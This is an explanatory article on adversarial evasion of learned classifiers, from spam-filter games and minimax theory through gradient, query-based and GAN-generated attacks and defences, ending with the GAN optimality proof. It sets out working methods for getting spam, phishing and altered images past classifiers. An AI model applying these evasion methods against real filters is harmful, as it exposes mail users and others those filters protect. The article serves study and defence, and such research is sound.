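# Evading learned classifiers: what generative adversarial training guarantees against fixed, retrained and adapting classifiers

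## Classifiers, attackers and the order of moves

A learned classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories using a rule derived from labelled examples. Mail providers use classifiers to keep out spam, antivirus companies to catch malware, and some schools and publishers to flag machine-written text. In each case, some people want to evade the classifier, which means changing or generating an input at the time of use so that the trained classifier gives it the wrong label. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) train one model to imitate genuine data and another to spot the imitations. Whether a theorem about GANs shows that the attacker must win in the end, as many people believe, depends a good deal on who has to commit first, what the other side can see, and whether the classifier can change afterwards.

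### Scores and thresholds

Most classifiers compute a score for each input and compare it with a threshold. During training, a naive Bayes spam filter, a common type, counts how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail, and uses the logarithm of the ratio as that word's weight. It scores a new message by adding its words' weights and a constant for how common spam is overall. Messages that score above the threshold go to the spam folder.

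The filter can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a legitimate message in the spam folder, and a false negative is a spam message in the inbox. Raising the threshold gives fewer false positives and more false negatives. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* points out that putting the threshold where spam is 50% likely works badly when spam is very rare or when losing a real message is the worse mistake.

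*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) tied the threshold to the penalty for each kind of error. The filter gained one point for every message sorted correctly and lost one for every spam message let through. It lost 10, 100 or 1,000 points, depending on the experiment, for every legitimate message sent to the spam folder. With a penalty of 10, calling a message spam gives the higher expected score only when the message is more than 5.5 times as likely to be spam as legitimate, a probability of about 85%. With a penalty of 1,000, the probability has to exceed 99.8%. On a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages, the filter missed 94 spam messages at the lowest penalty and 165 at the highest.

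A spam filter can miss some spam even when nobody is attacking it. An attacker only has to bring a spam message's score below the threshold, so setting the threshold high to protect legitimate mail also reduces how much the attacker has to lower the score.

### What the attacker knows, and what has to survive

A threat model states the limits on what the attacker knows, may query and may change. Claims about evasion mean little without one. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), sorts attacks by the attacker's knowledge. A "white-box" attacker has full access to the model, including its structure and training data. This strong assumption is useful mainly for testing a system against the worst case. A "black-box" attacker can only submit inputs and see what comes back, which may be a score or just the final label. An attacker who can't even submit queries can still build a substitute classifier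 and find inputs that evade it, and these often evade the real one too. Many cases lie in between, such as an attacker who knows the model's design but not its parameters.

In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the attack after the defence is complete, knowing how it works. NIST observes that the field has a history of publishing defences that were tested against weak attackers and then broken by stronger attacks.

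The payload constraint also limits what the attacker may change, because an evading input must still do its job. Spam must still sell, malware must still run, and an altered photograph must still show the same object. In *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025) show with a small example what happens when a model of the attacker omits this constraint. They trained a classifier to catch a phishing message claiming that the reader's account "has been compromised". Changing the phrase to "is in danger" evaded detection, and a standard measure of similarity in meaning scored the two versions at 0.992 out of 1. A string of random letters scored only 0.735 but did better on the attacker's mathematical objective. An attacker model with no payload constraint would therefore choose gibberish, and a defender who trained against that model would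 be preparing for messages that no spammer has any use for. Their remedy is to require a minimum similarity to the original message, for example 0.9.

### Why it can be bad to go first

Game theory can model two sides that each choose with the other in mind. In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. A best response is the strategy that does best against a given strategy of the opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither side gains by changing alone. The equilibrium is pure if neither side randomises and mixed if at least one does.

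Rock-paper-scissors shows why a player might randomise. Suppose a win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. A player who has to announce a single move in advance loses, because the opponent can choose the move that beats it. The game therefore has no pure equilibrium. If the first player instead announces a plan to play each move with probability 1/3, the opponent wins, loses and ties equally often with any move, and the average payoff is 0. Going first is then no disadvantage, provided that the opponent learns only the probabilities and not the move that chance picks. If both players adopt this plan, they are in a mixed equilibrium. To confirm this, it is enough to check that neither player would gain by switching to a single fixed move. The University of Edinburgh's *Nash equilibrium and zero sum games* (2025) gives this shortcut for mixed equilibria in general.

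John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the same holds for every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves. Write V(p, q) for the first player's expected payoff when the players use mixed strategies p and q. The minimax theorem is the equation

max_p min_q V(p, q) = min_q max_p V(p, q).

The left side is what the first player can guarantee if they announce p before the opponent chooses. The right side is what the first player gets if the opponent must announce q first. The two sides are equal, and the number they share is the value of the game.

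*Zero Sum Games and the MinMax Theorem* (Roth, 2017) proves the minmax theorem with an argument that resembles an arms race. Suppose that moving second gives the maximizer, the player who wants a high payoff, a fixed advantage over moving first. The two players play many rounds. The minimizer adjusts their probabilities after each round by a learning rule, and the maximizer always plays a best response, so the average payoff is at least what moving second guarantees the maximizer. But the learning rule also keeps the average close to what the minimizer's best single move in hindsight would have allowed, which is no more than the maximizer could have guaranteed by moving first. With n moves and T rounds, the error is at most 2√(log n / T). After enough rounds, this is smaller than the supposed advantage, which is a contradiction. The proof concerns averages over many rounds and does not require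 the players' strategies to converge.

Von Neumann's theorem does not cover classifiers as it stands, because the possible classifiers and attacks are infinite in number. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) studied the case where neither side randomises and the attacker incurs a small penalty for each change. No pure equilibrium exists in this case, for much the same reason as in rock-paper-scissors. The attacker's best response is to move only the inputs close enough to the classifier's boundary to cross it (or to reach it, if the penalty depends on distance). This clears the original class from a strip on one side of the boundary. The defender's best response is then to relabel the strip, after which the old attack is no longer the best one.

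Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, let both sides randomise. In their introductory example, half of all inputs belong to one class and sit at 0 on a line. The rest belong to a second class and are split equally between −1 and +1. The attacker may move any input by at most 1. The defender has two classifiers, each of which gets one of the outer points wrong even without an attack, an error rate of 1/4. Under attack, either classifier used alone is wrong every time. If the defender instead tosses a coin between them for each input, pushing a middle input left fools only one classifier and pushing it right fools only the other. Half of the attacks on the middle inputs then fail, and the overall error rate drops to 3/4. If the attacker always pushed right, the defender could respond by always using the classifier that this doesn't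 fool, so the attacker should toss a coin as well, and then neither side can improve. This result depends on restricting the defender to those two classifiers, since a rule that gave every input the same label would be wrong only half the time. Meunier and colleagues also prove, under mild conditions on how errors count, that the general game has a value and that the two sides can come as close as they like to a mixed equilibrium.

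This applies to a working filter only under two conditions. First, the coin toss has to stay hidden until the attacker has acted. If a company picks one of its two models at random and then runs it all year, it has committed to a pure strategy against any attacker who can study that model. Second, the game has to be zero-sum. Real games usually are not quite zero-sum, because a spammer spends effort on changes that bring the mail provider no benefit.

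### Spam as a game, and as a search

Dalvi and colleagues included those costs in their model from the start. In their game, each change to a message has a cost for the attacker, who receives a reward if the message gets through and leaves it unchanged if disguising it would cost more than the reward. The costs represent the payload constraint, since a spammer will not alter an email so much that it no longer helps to sell the product. Dalvi and colleagues assume that both sides know everything about each other, which they admit is unlikely in practice. The attacker's task is then to find the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the score below the threshold.

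In the simplest experiment, the attacker could only add words to spam. Each added word lost the attacker one point and each spam message that got through earned 20, so the attacker could add up to 20 words without a net loss, and chose those most typical of legitimate mail. At the lowest penalty for false positives, the plain filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that accounts for the attack. For each incoming message, it identifies the spam messages an attacker would have disguised as this one and includes their probability when classifying it. That filter missed 93 spam messages and produced no false positives. When the attacker replaced words with synonyms instead, the plain filter missed 408 and the new one 164.

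Much of this striking recovery came from the order of moves. The attacker had optimised against the plain filter, assuming nobody expected an attack, and the defender then moved last, with an exact model of what the attacker would do. When Dalvi and colleagues ran further rounds of the word-adding game, the two sides never reached an equilibrium. Innocent-looking words became suspicious once spammers used them and began to look innocent again after spammers dropped them, so the filter's performance swung between two levels.

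*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) dropped the assumption that the attacker has full knowledge of the classifier. The attacker has one spam message to deliver, one legitimate message that passes the filter, and a test account that shows whether a message gets through. The goal is to get the spam past the filter by changing as few words as possible. The attacker starts from the legitimate message, treated as a heavily altered version of the spam. They undo the alterations one at a time, keeping each reversal if the message still passes, and then look for pairs of alterations that a single different one could replace. For filters that add up word weights, Lowd and Meek proved that the result has at most twice the minimum number of changes, and that the number of queries grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

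They tested the method on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. With a list of 23,000 English words to draw on, the median disguise took 23 word changes against a naive Bayes filter and 10 against a maximum entropy filter, another model that adds up word weights. More than half of the disguises used at most 17% more word changes than the minimum, and none used over 50% more. Both filters were strict, with thresholds low enough to flag 10% of legitimate mail.

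The median run against naive Bayes needed 261,000 queries (test messages), or 25,000 if the attacker used only the 1,000 most common words. In 16.3% of the runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% of those against the other filter, the attack could not start because the search found no word that changed the filter's classification. The medians exclude these runs. Lowd and Meek had designed the method to make proofs easy rather than to save queries, and NIST reports that recent query attacks typically need fewer than 1,000.

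### Classifiers that stay put and classifiers that change

Making hundreds of thousands of queries is only worthwhile if the filter stays the same until the attacker has finished. Lowd and Meek ended by asking whether knowing how to defeat a spam filter today would still help tomorrow if its owners retrain it often. The answer depends on how the filter changes.

A fixed classifier does not change while the attacker works on it. The defender has committed and the attacker moves last, with as much time as the threat model allows. A classifier that randomises also counts as fixed if its probabilities stay the same. A retrained classifier is one that the defender refits between rounds on attacks already seen, as in the repeated game of Dalvi and colleagues, so the two sides take turns and each answers the other's previous move. An adapting classifier changes its behaviour during use, in response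 to the inputs or queries it receives. A filter that became stricter with a sender after a run of nearly identical test messages would be one, and against it the attacker's own probing alters the thing being probed. (An adaptive attack is something else: there it is the attacker who adjusts to the defence.)

Researchers disagree about the outcome of this contest. Some argue that an attacker who keeps improving against a classifier will eventually produce output indistinguishable from genuine data, making detection hopeless. Sceptics answer that fooling one detector proves little, because that detector may be flawed and the fake still easy to identify by other means. Many who build defences believe that a classifier trained against attacks can withstand them, at least while the attacker's changes stay within stated limits.

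## How attackers make inputs that a classifier gets wrong

Everyone in this dispute agrees that attackers can find inputs that evade classifiers. Simple arithmetic shows why this is true of a classifier that adds up weights.

### Many small changes

Suppose a classifier computes the score w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ with weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and blocks every input that scores above 0. The input x = (0.3, 0.1, 0.2) scores 0.6 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.6, so the classifier blocks it. An attacker who can change each feature by at most ε = 0.2 can reduce the score by lowering features with positive weights and raising features with negative weights. The best attack changes every feature by the full 0.2, which turns x into (0.1, 0.3, 0). This input scores 0.2 − 0.3 + 0 = −0.1 and passes. The largest possible drop is always ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.2 × 3.5 = 0.7.

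With three features, the attacker needs fairly large changes. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that much smaller changes are enough when there are thousands of features. If each of n features can change by at most ε and the weights have average size m, the score can fall by εmn, which grows with n. For example, a classifier with 3,000 features might repeat the three weights above a thousand times. Its absolute weights then sum to 3,500, so if an input again scores 0.6, changing each feature by less than 0.0002 is enough to cancel the score.

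Random changes of the same size would move the score very little. If a coin toss decides whether each feature goes up or down by ε, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by about 72ε instead of 3,500ε. So a classifier can handle noise well and still fail against an attacker who knows the signs of its weights.

Digital images often store each pixel in 8 bits, which discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range. A classifier should treat two images the same way if no pixel differs by even that much, but it can fail to because it multiplies each small difference by a weight and adds up the results. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a simple linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of digit images, and the model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. They allowed each pixel to change by 0.25 on a scale from 0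 to 1. A change that large is easy to see, but people can still read the digits because nearly every MNIST pixel is either ink or blank paper.

The argument depends on features that can change by small amounts. An email can't contain a fraction of a word, so the spam attacks described earlier had to change whole words. Researchers developed most of the methods below on images, where any pixel can change slightly and small changes usually leave the payload intact.

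### Following the gradient

In a neural network, the effect of one pixel depends on the others, so no single weight describes it. An attacker can instead use the gradient, which lists how fast an output would change if each pixel rose slightly. Near a given image, the gradient can be used as the weights were in the linear example. Attackers usually take the gradient of the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Software for training networks already computes gradients, so a white-box attacker can get this one easily.

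Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

Here J is the loss, θ the network's parameters, x the image and y its correct label. The method changes each pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. If the loss is a linear function of the pixels, no other change of that size raises it more, and for the 3s and 7s the method is exact. On a neural network it is an approximation, but with ε = 0.25 it made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, ε = 0.1 produced an error rate of 87.15%.

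Goodfellow and colleagues took this success as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this explanation. Many networks are made of linear pieces, and the linear account predicts that an image and its altered version will lie on the same piece. The paper found that they lie on different pieces, and that the path taken by the fast gradient method crosses more pieces than a path in a random direction. However, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tracked a network's score for the attacker's chosen label along the line from an image to its altered version and found that it changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can be true, since a graph made of many short linear pieces can still be nearly straight overall.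 The attack works either way, but the reason it works is not settled.

If the loss curves, a single long step can overshoot or head in a poor direction. Projected gradient descent takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y))).

L is again the loss, α is the step size, and Π is projection, which moves the result back to the nearest point within the allowed distance of the original image. The method searches for the change δ that maximises L(θ, x + δ, y) among the changes the threat model permits. The fast gradient sign method tries to solve the same problem in one step.

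The search may not find the maximum, because the loss may have many separate peaks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much this matters by starting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at peaks that were far apart but almost equally high. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better. They acknowledged that a much higher peak could exist where such searches rarely reach, so a failed search does not prove that an image is safe.

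Carlini and Wagner turned the problem around. They fixed the wrong label t that they wanted and looked for the smallest change that produces it. Their objective is

minimise ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1,

where

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ ).

The first term measures the size of the change. The second compares raw scores, written Z, which the network computes before converting them into probabilities. It is positive while any other label scores higher than t and falls to zero when t ties with the highest of them. Setting κ above zero makes the search continue until t leads by that margin. The constant c balances the two terms. If c is too small, the search leaves the image unchanged, and if c is too large, it puts too much weight on changing the label and alters the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest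 c that works. To keep pixels in range, they write each one as ½(tanh(v) + 1), which is always between 0 and 1, and let the search adjust v.

Using raw scores instead of probabilities makes a big difference. When a network is almost certain of its answer, a small change to the image barely affects the probabilities, so the gradient is too small to guide the search well. For one objective based on probabilities, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about one millionth at the original image and one half at the nearest altered image that fooled the network, so no single value of c suits both. The same weakness had made defensive distillation, one of many defences that researchers later broke, look much stronger than it was.

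The result also depends on how the size of a change is measured. Three measures are common: the number of pixels changed, the Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared changes), and the largest change to any pixel. In the three-feature example, changing each feature by 0.17 brings the score down to 0, with a Euclidean distance of 0.30. The smallest change by Euclidean distance moves each feature in proportion to its weight, by −0.23, +0.11 and −0.06, for a distance of 0.26.

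Carlini and Wagner compared their attack with gradient sign methods on MNIST, using each to make the classifier output a randomly chosen wrong label. The single-step method succeeded on 42% of images, even with ε as large as it needed. A version with many small steps always succeeded, and its largest pixel change averaged 0.19. Their own attack also always succeeded, with an average of 0.16. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, they could make the classifier give an image any label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel. No attack took more than a few minutes per image.

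Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that none of these distance measures captures what a person sees. They also started from a black image and found the smallest changes that made the network classify it as each digit, but none of the results looked like a digit to a person. A distance limit preserves the payload only when the starting image already contains it and the limit is tight enough.

### When the attacker sees only the answers

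A black-box attacker can't compute the gradient but can often estimate it. Suppose the classifier in the three-feature example reports its score. The attacker raises each feature by 0.01 in turn and sees the score change by 0.02, −0.01 and 0.005. Dividing by 0.01 gives the weights 2, −1 and 0.5. This takes four queries, including one for the original input. With 3,000 features it would take 3,001. On a neural network, the attacker would also have to repeat the estimate after each step, because the gradient changes with the input.

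Attackers can save queries by changing all the features at once in random directions. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, give the usual estimate:

∇f(x) ≈ (1/m) Σᵢ [ (f(x + μuᵢ) − f(x)) / μ ] uᵢ.

An attacker can use queries to estimate the gradient of f, the probability of the top label minus that of the runner-up. The attacker draws m random directions uᵢ, takes a small step μ from the input along each, and averages the directions, weighting each by the change in f. The attacker then moves the input against the estimated gradient to close the gap between the two labels. Each estimate takes m + 1 queries and is noisy when m is small. Random search proposes a change to the input without estimating the gradient, and keeps the change only if f falls.

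An attacker who sees only labels learns nothing from most queries, because nearly all small changes leave the label the same unless the input is close to the boundary between two labels. The attacker can find that boundary by taking one blocked input and one that passes, then repeatedly testing the midpoint between them. Ten tests narrow the crossing point to about a thousandth of the original distance. Repeating this along different lines shows where the boundary is closest to the blocked input. Lowd and Meek's attack on spam filters also needed only labels.

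Some new defences try to make query results less useful to attackers. Javeri and colleagues alter the probabilities a classifier reports without changing the classifier itself. Their method keeps the top label, limits the total change to the probabilities, and within that limit chooses values whose gradient points as far as possible from the true gradient. An attacker who follows the estimated gradient then tends to move in the wrong direction. They tested the method on two image collections (CIFAR-10 and ImageNet), with three network designs and four attacks, and report much lower attack success with no loss of accuracy on ordinary images.

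Javeri and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument that the defence provably slows the attack, but it doesn't prove this. Without the defence, the theory gives an upper bound on how far the attacker can remain from a point where the gradient vanishes, and reaching such a point counts as success. After T steps the bound is proportional to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many steps. With the defence, the bound gains an extra term that more steps do not shrink, as long as the false gradient keeps pointing against the true one. Raising an upper bound only removes a guarantee that the attacker used to have. To prove that the attack needs more queries, they would need a lower bound. The support for their claim therefore comes from the experiments, which concern attackers who use scores. Because the defence never changes the top label, an attacker who looks only at labels sees exactly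 what they would have seen without it.

Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, address attackers who see only labels. They train many classifiers, each on a different subset of the features, and let a random selection of them answer each query. Near the boundary, the same input may pass once and fail the next time, which disrupts the midpoint search. They measure success by how many queries an attacker needs to find an input that evades detection, and report an improvement on synthetic data. Javeri and colleagues object to random defences in general, because an attacker can submit the same input repeatedly and average the results. This takes extra queries, which matters if the owner charges for them or watches for unusual traffic. Both defences are fixed classifiers in the sense used earlier, since neither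 responds to an attacker's history of queries.

Attackers can also avoid most queries by developing the attack on their own model. In the three-feature example, suppose the attacker doesn't know the weights but has trained a substitute with weights (1.5, −0.5, 1). The attack uses only the signs of the weights, which the substitute has right even though all its values are wrong. It therefore produces the same altered input as before, and the real classifier passes it. If the substitute had the wrong sign for the third weight, the attacker would raise that feature instead of lowering it. The real classifier's score would then fall by 0.5 instead of 0.7, to 0.1, and it would still block the input.

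Goodfellow and colleagues argued that altered inputs transfer between networks because models trained for the same task learn similar weights, so a change that causes errors in one tends to cause errors in another. Their results show that transfer can be quite uneven between an ordinary network and one trained on inputs from the fast gradient method. The ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of altered digits made by attacking it directly and 40.9% of those made with the adversarially trained network. The adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of those made with the ordinary network.

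Carlini and Wagner's margin κ can help inputs made against a substitute classifier fool the real one. An input that barely crosses the substitute's boundary may not cross the real classifier's, which is slightly different. They therefore pushed inputs further across the boundary, and found that those made against an unprotected network also fooled a protected one. Another approach, adversarial example games, trains a generator against a whole family of possible classifiers.

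### Generating an input from nothing

All of these attacks start from an existing input and try not to alter it too much, but an attacker can avoid that restriction by making a new input. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a stop sign. One attacker puts stickers on a real sign, while another manufactures a new sign with a different size and lettering that drivers still recognise. The second attacker can use any image that people label correctly and the classifier does not. Such images include those made by successful small changes, so this approach covers all the earlier attacks and many more.

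The freedom to make an image from nothing also makes the payload harder to check. If an attacker changes an image of a 3 only slightly, it still shows a 3. An image made from nothing has no original to take a label from, so a person has to look at it to label it.

Song and colleagues used a GAN to produce the images. The generator in a GAN turns a list of random numbers, z, into an image, and the discriminator learns to tell such images from genuine ones. Each trains against the other. Their version also takes a label as input, so that they can ask for a 3, and includes an extra classifier that learns to recognise the labels. Song and colleagues trained this system in the usual way, without involving the classifier they meant to attack. They then froze the generator and searched for a z that minimised

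−log f(target label | image) + λ₁ · (distance of z from a random start) − λ₂ · log c(intended label | image).

The first term falls as the attacked classifier f becomes more confident in the wrong label. The second penalises z only when it moves beyond a small distance from its starting point, which keeps the searches from all ending at the same image. The third favours images that the GAN's extra classifier, c, classifies as the intended digit. No term uses the discriminator to check whether the image looks genuine, so realism has to come from the generator's earlier training. *AT-GAN* (2019) points out that an image can be given the intended label by c without looking realistic to a person, which is why the method needs human judges.

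Five people labelled each image, and the majority vote set its label. The table compares the results with those of attacks that make small changes to existing images. For the two certified classifiers, proofs show that small changes cannot alter the classifier's answer on most images. These proofs set the upper limits in the first two rows. The other three classifiers used adversarial training, which trains a classifier on the worst inputs that an attack can find.

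| Classifier attacked | Small changes to existing images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST), first certified classifier | at most 35.0% | 86.6% |
| Digits (MNIST), second certified classifier | at most 5.8% | 88.8% |
| Digits (MNIST), adversarially trained | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| House numbers (SVHN), adversarially trained | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| Faces (CelebA), adversarially trained | 20.5% | 91.1% |

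The two columns measure slightly different things. For the certified classifiers, every generated image fooled the classifier by design, and the percentage is the share that people read as the intended digit. The limits on small changes are shares of existing images. In the last three rows, small changes only had to produce any wrong label, while the generated images had to produce a particular one. Song and colleagues say that they did not break the certified defences, whose proofs never covered new images. The results still show that a guarantee about small changes gives little protection against an attacker who isn't limited to them.

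When people saw a generated image next to a genuine one, they could still pick out the fake 76.8% of the time for the first certified classifier, compared with 50% for guessing. They picked out the fakes made by small-change attacks 92.9% of the time, when the limit on the size of the change was raised until those attacks succeeded equally often.

This kind of search does not need the attacked classifier's gradient. *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (2022) searches over z in a more advanced image generator, StyleGAN2, using only queries to the classifier.

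In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) trained the generator itself to fool a particular classifier. Their loss has two parts. The first is the ordinary GAN loss, which falls as the discriminator rates the images as more genuine. The second is the classifier's score for the intended label minus its highest score for any other label, which is negative when the classifier is wrong. Training continues to update the discriminator but leaves the attacked classifier fixed.

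Only the first part comes from GAN training, and alone it would not produce a good attack on a digit classifier. A generator that minimised it perfectly would produce images just like genuine digits, and the best MNIST classifiers get only about 0.2% of those wrong. To fool the classifier more often, the generator needs the second part, which moves its images away from typical genuine digits. But when a classifier is used only to tell genuine inputs from fake ones, looking genuine is the same as evading it, so the GAN loss and the attacker's aim largely coincide.

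Dunn and colleagues measured how strongly the two parts pulled against each other. They compared the directions in which each would adjust the generator, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and −1 means opposite directions. When they trained a generator from scratch on both parts, the figure drifted towards −1. They eased the conflict by training on the GAN loss alone first and adding the attack afterwards. They also replaced the sum of the two parts with the product

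s(GAN loss) · s(attack loss), where s(l) = 1 + eˡ for l ≤ 0 and 2 + l for l > 0.

The attack factor falls steadily as the attack improves until the classifier is wrong, then levels off, so there is less to gain from making the classifier more wrong. The attack still tended to dominate, so training had to include some steps that used the GAN loss alone.

Human judges agreed with the intended digit for 80% of the images that fooled one of the certified MNIST classifiers and 90% of those that fooled an ordinary classifier. When asked to find the one generated image in a set of ten, the judges missed it half the time for the certified classifier. They would have missed it 90% of the time if the generated images had been indistinguishable from the others. These results are roughly level with those of Song and colleagues' method in both success and realism.

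Dunn and colleagues report that a trained generator makes evading images 400 to 2,000 times more efficiently than the earlier method. It is faster because it makes each image in a single pass, while the earlier method needs 100 to 500 rounds of search per image, each with a forward and a backward pass through two networks. The comparison leaves out the computation needed to train the generator for the attack, so the gain matters much less to someone who needs one evading input than to someone who wants thousands.

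Dunn and colleagues also adapted BigGAN, a large generator of photographs, to attack an ImageNet classifier. Within 40 training steps, the classifier got over 99% of the generated images wrong, though that figure does not measure whether people could still recognise the objects. When they aimed for particular wrong labels, more than 10% of the images received the chosen label after about 100 steps, but a standard measure of image quality typically fell from 70 to 12. They suspected that longer training would recover some of the lost realism.

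Training the generator against its target also lets the attacker respond when the target changes. Adversarial training on the generated images quickly stopped the earlier search method, because that method's generator stays frozen and can run out of useful images. Dunn and colleagues instead adapted their generator each time the classifier had learned from the last batch. After 30 rounds, the generator could still fool the classifier more than 80% of the time.

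## The case that an attacker's output becomes indistinguishable from genuine data

People who expect the attacker to win usually point to a theorem rather than to an experiment like that of Dunn and colleagues, which involved one generator and one classifier and can't show how such contests end in general. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced GANs in *Generative Adversarial Nets* and worked out what happens when both sides play perfectly. They compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, who push each other to improve until nobody can tell the counterfeits from real money.

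If the theorem applied to real attackers, it would prove much more than a list of successful attacks could. When an attack fools one classifier, a better classifier might still have caught it. But if the attacker's output has exactly the same distribution as genuine data, no classifier can do better than guessing.

### The game and its optimum

Write G(z) for the input that the generator makes from random noise z, and D(x) for the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an input x is genuine. (A high score therefore means "genuine" here, while for the spam filters it meant "spam".) The two play the game

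min_G max_D V(D, G) = E_{x∼p_data}[log D(x)] + E_{z∼p_z}[log(1 − D(G(z)))].

E stands for an average, p_data for the distribution of genuine data and p_z for the distribution of the noise. The discriminator raises V by scoring genuine inputs near 1 and generated ones near 0, and the generator tries to lower V. Because "min" comes before "max", the generator commits first and the discriminator then plays its best response, which puts the attacker in the weaker position.

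Suppose messages come in three kinds, A, B and C, and the classifier sees only a message's kind. The shares of A, B and C are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 among genuine messages, and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 among the attacker's. Every kind serves the attacker's purpose equally well, so the payload constraint does not limit the mix.

Write p_g for the distribution of the generator's output. For each x, the discriminator's choice of D(x) contributes

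p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x))

to V. A discriminator with no limits can choose each D(x) separately, so it is enough to maximise a log y + b log(1 − y) for fixed a and b. The slope, a/y − b/(1 − y), is positive for small y, negative for large y, and zero at y = a/(a + b). The optimal discriminator is therefore

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)).

In the example, the optimal scores are 0.5/0.7 = 0.714 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.2/0.7 = 0.286 for C.

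The next step is to put D* back into V, which leaves a quantity that depends only on the generator. Let m be the average of the two distributions, (p_data + p_g)/2. Then D*(x) equals ½ · p_data(x)/m(x), and 1 − D*(x) equals ½ · p_g(x)/m(x). Each ½ contributes −log 2, and the rest is a pair of Kullback–Leibler divergences, where KL(p‖m) means the average under p of log(p/m):

max_D V(D, G) = −log 4 + KL(p_data‖m) + KL(p_g‖m) = −log 4 + 2 · JSD(p_data, p_g).

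JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the mean of those two KL terms. It is never negative and is zero only when the distributions are equal. For the three kinds of message, using natural logarithms, KL(p_data‖m) is 0.5 log(0.5/0.35) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.3) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.35) = 0.178 + 0 − 0.112 = 0.066 nats. KL(p_g‖m) is the same by symmetry, so the JSD is also 0.066 nats.

The generator can't change −log 4, so it can only do better by reducing the divergence. The unique optimum is p_g = p_data, where D* is 1/2 for every input and V equals −log 4. The discriminator would get the same value by ignoring its input and always answering 1/2. The table shows an attacker moving towards this optimum by sending fewer Cs and more As.

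| Attacker's shares of A, B, C | Optimal scores for A, B, C | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.714, 0.500, 0.286 | 0.066 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.625, 0.500, 0.333 | 0.030 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.556, 0.500, 0.400 | 0.008 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.500, 0.500, 0.500 | 0 |

### Getting to the optimum

An attacker may not reach an optimum even if one exists. Under Goodfellow and colleagues' convergence proposition, p_g converges to p_data if the generator and discriminator have enough capacity, the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, and each update of p_g improves the criterion above.

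The proof relies on V being linear in p_g for a fixed discriminator. The maximum of V over all discriminators is therefore convex in p_g, so any local minimum the attacker reaches is also a global minimum. To find the downhill direction, the attacker can treat the current best discriminator as fixed. In the example, log(1 − D*) is −1.25 for A and −0.34 for C, so shifting one message in a hundred from C to A lowers V by about 0.009. The discriminator then recomputes its scores, and the attacker takes another small step.

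The attacker's steps have to be small. Sending only A in response to the first set of scores would raise the divergence from 0.066 to 0.216, because a stream of As looks less like genuine mail than the original mix did.

In full, the proposition assumes the following:

- Both sides have unlimited capacity. The generator can produce any distribution and the discriminator can compute any function.
- The distributions are known, so the averages in V are exact and nobody has to estimate them from a sample.
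- The discriminator is at its optimum for the current generator before every update.
- The updates are small, and they change p_g itself instead of the parameters of a network that produces it.

In the three-message example, these conditions are easy to satisfy because the attacker adjusts only three numbers. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that real networks are far from this. A network can produce only a limited family of distributions, and training adjusts its parameters rather than the distribution directly, which brings back the multiple critical points that convexity had ruled out. They justified using networks by their excellent performance in practice, "despite their lack of theoretical guarantees".

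Their training procedure also departs from the proposition, which assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step. That would take too much computation and, on a finite dataset, would make the discriminator overfit, so they alternated between updating the two networks. In their experiments, they updated the discriminator once for each generator update. If the generator is trained too much without updating the discriminator, it may turn many different noise values into the same output and lose the variety of real data. They called this "the Helvetica scenario".

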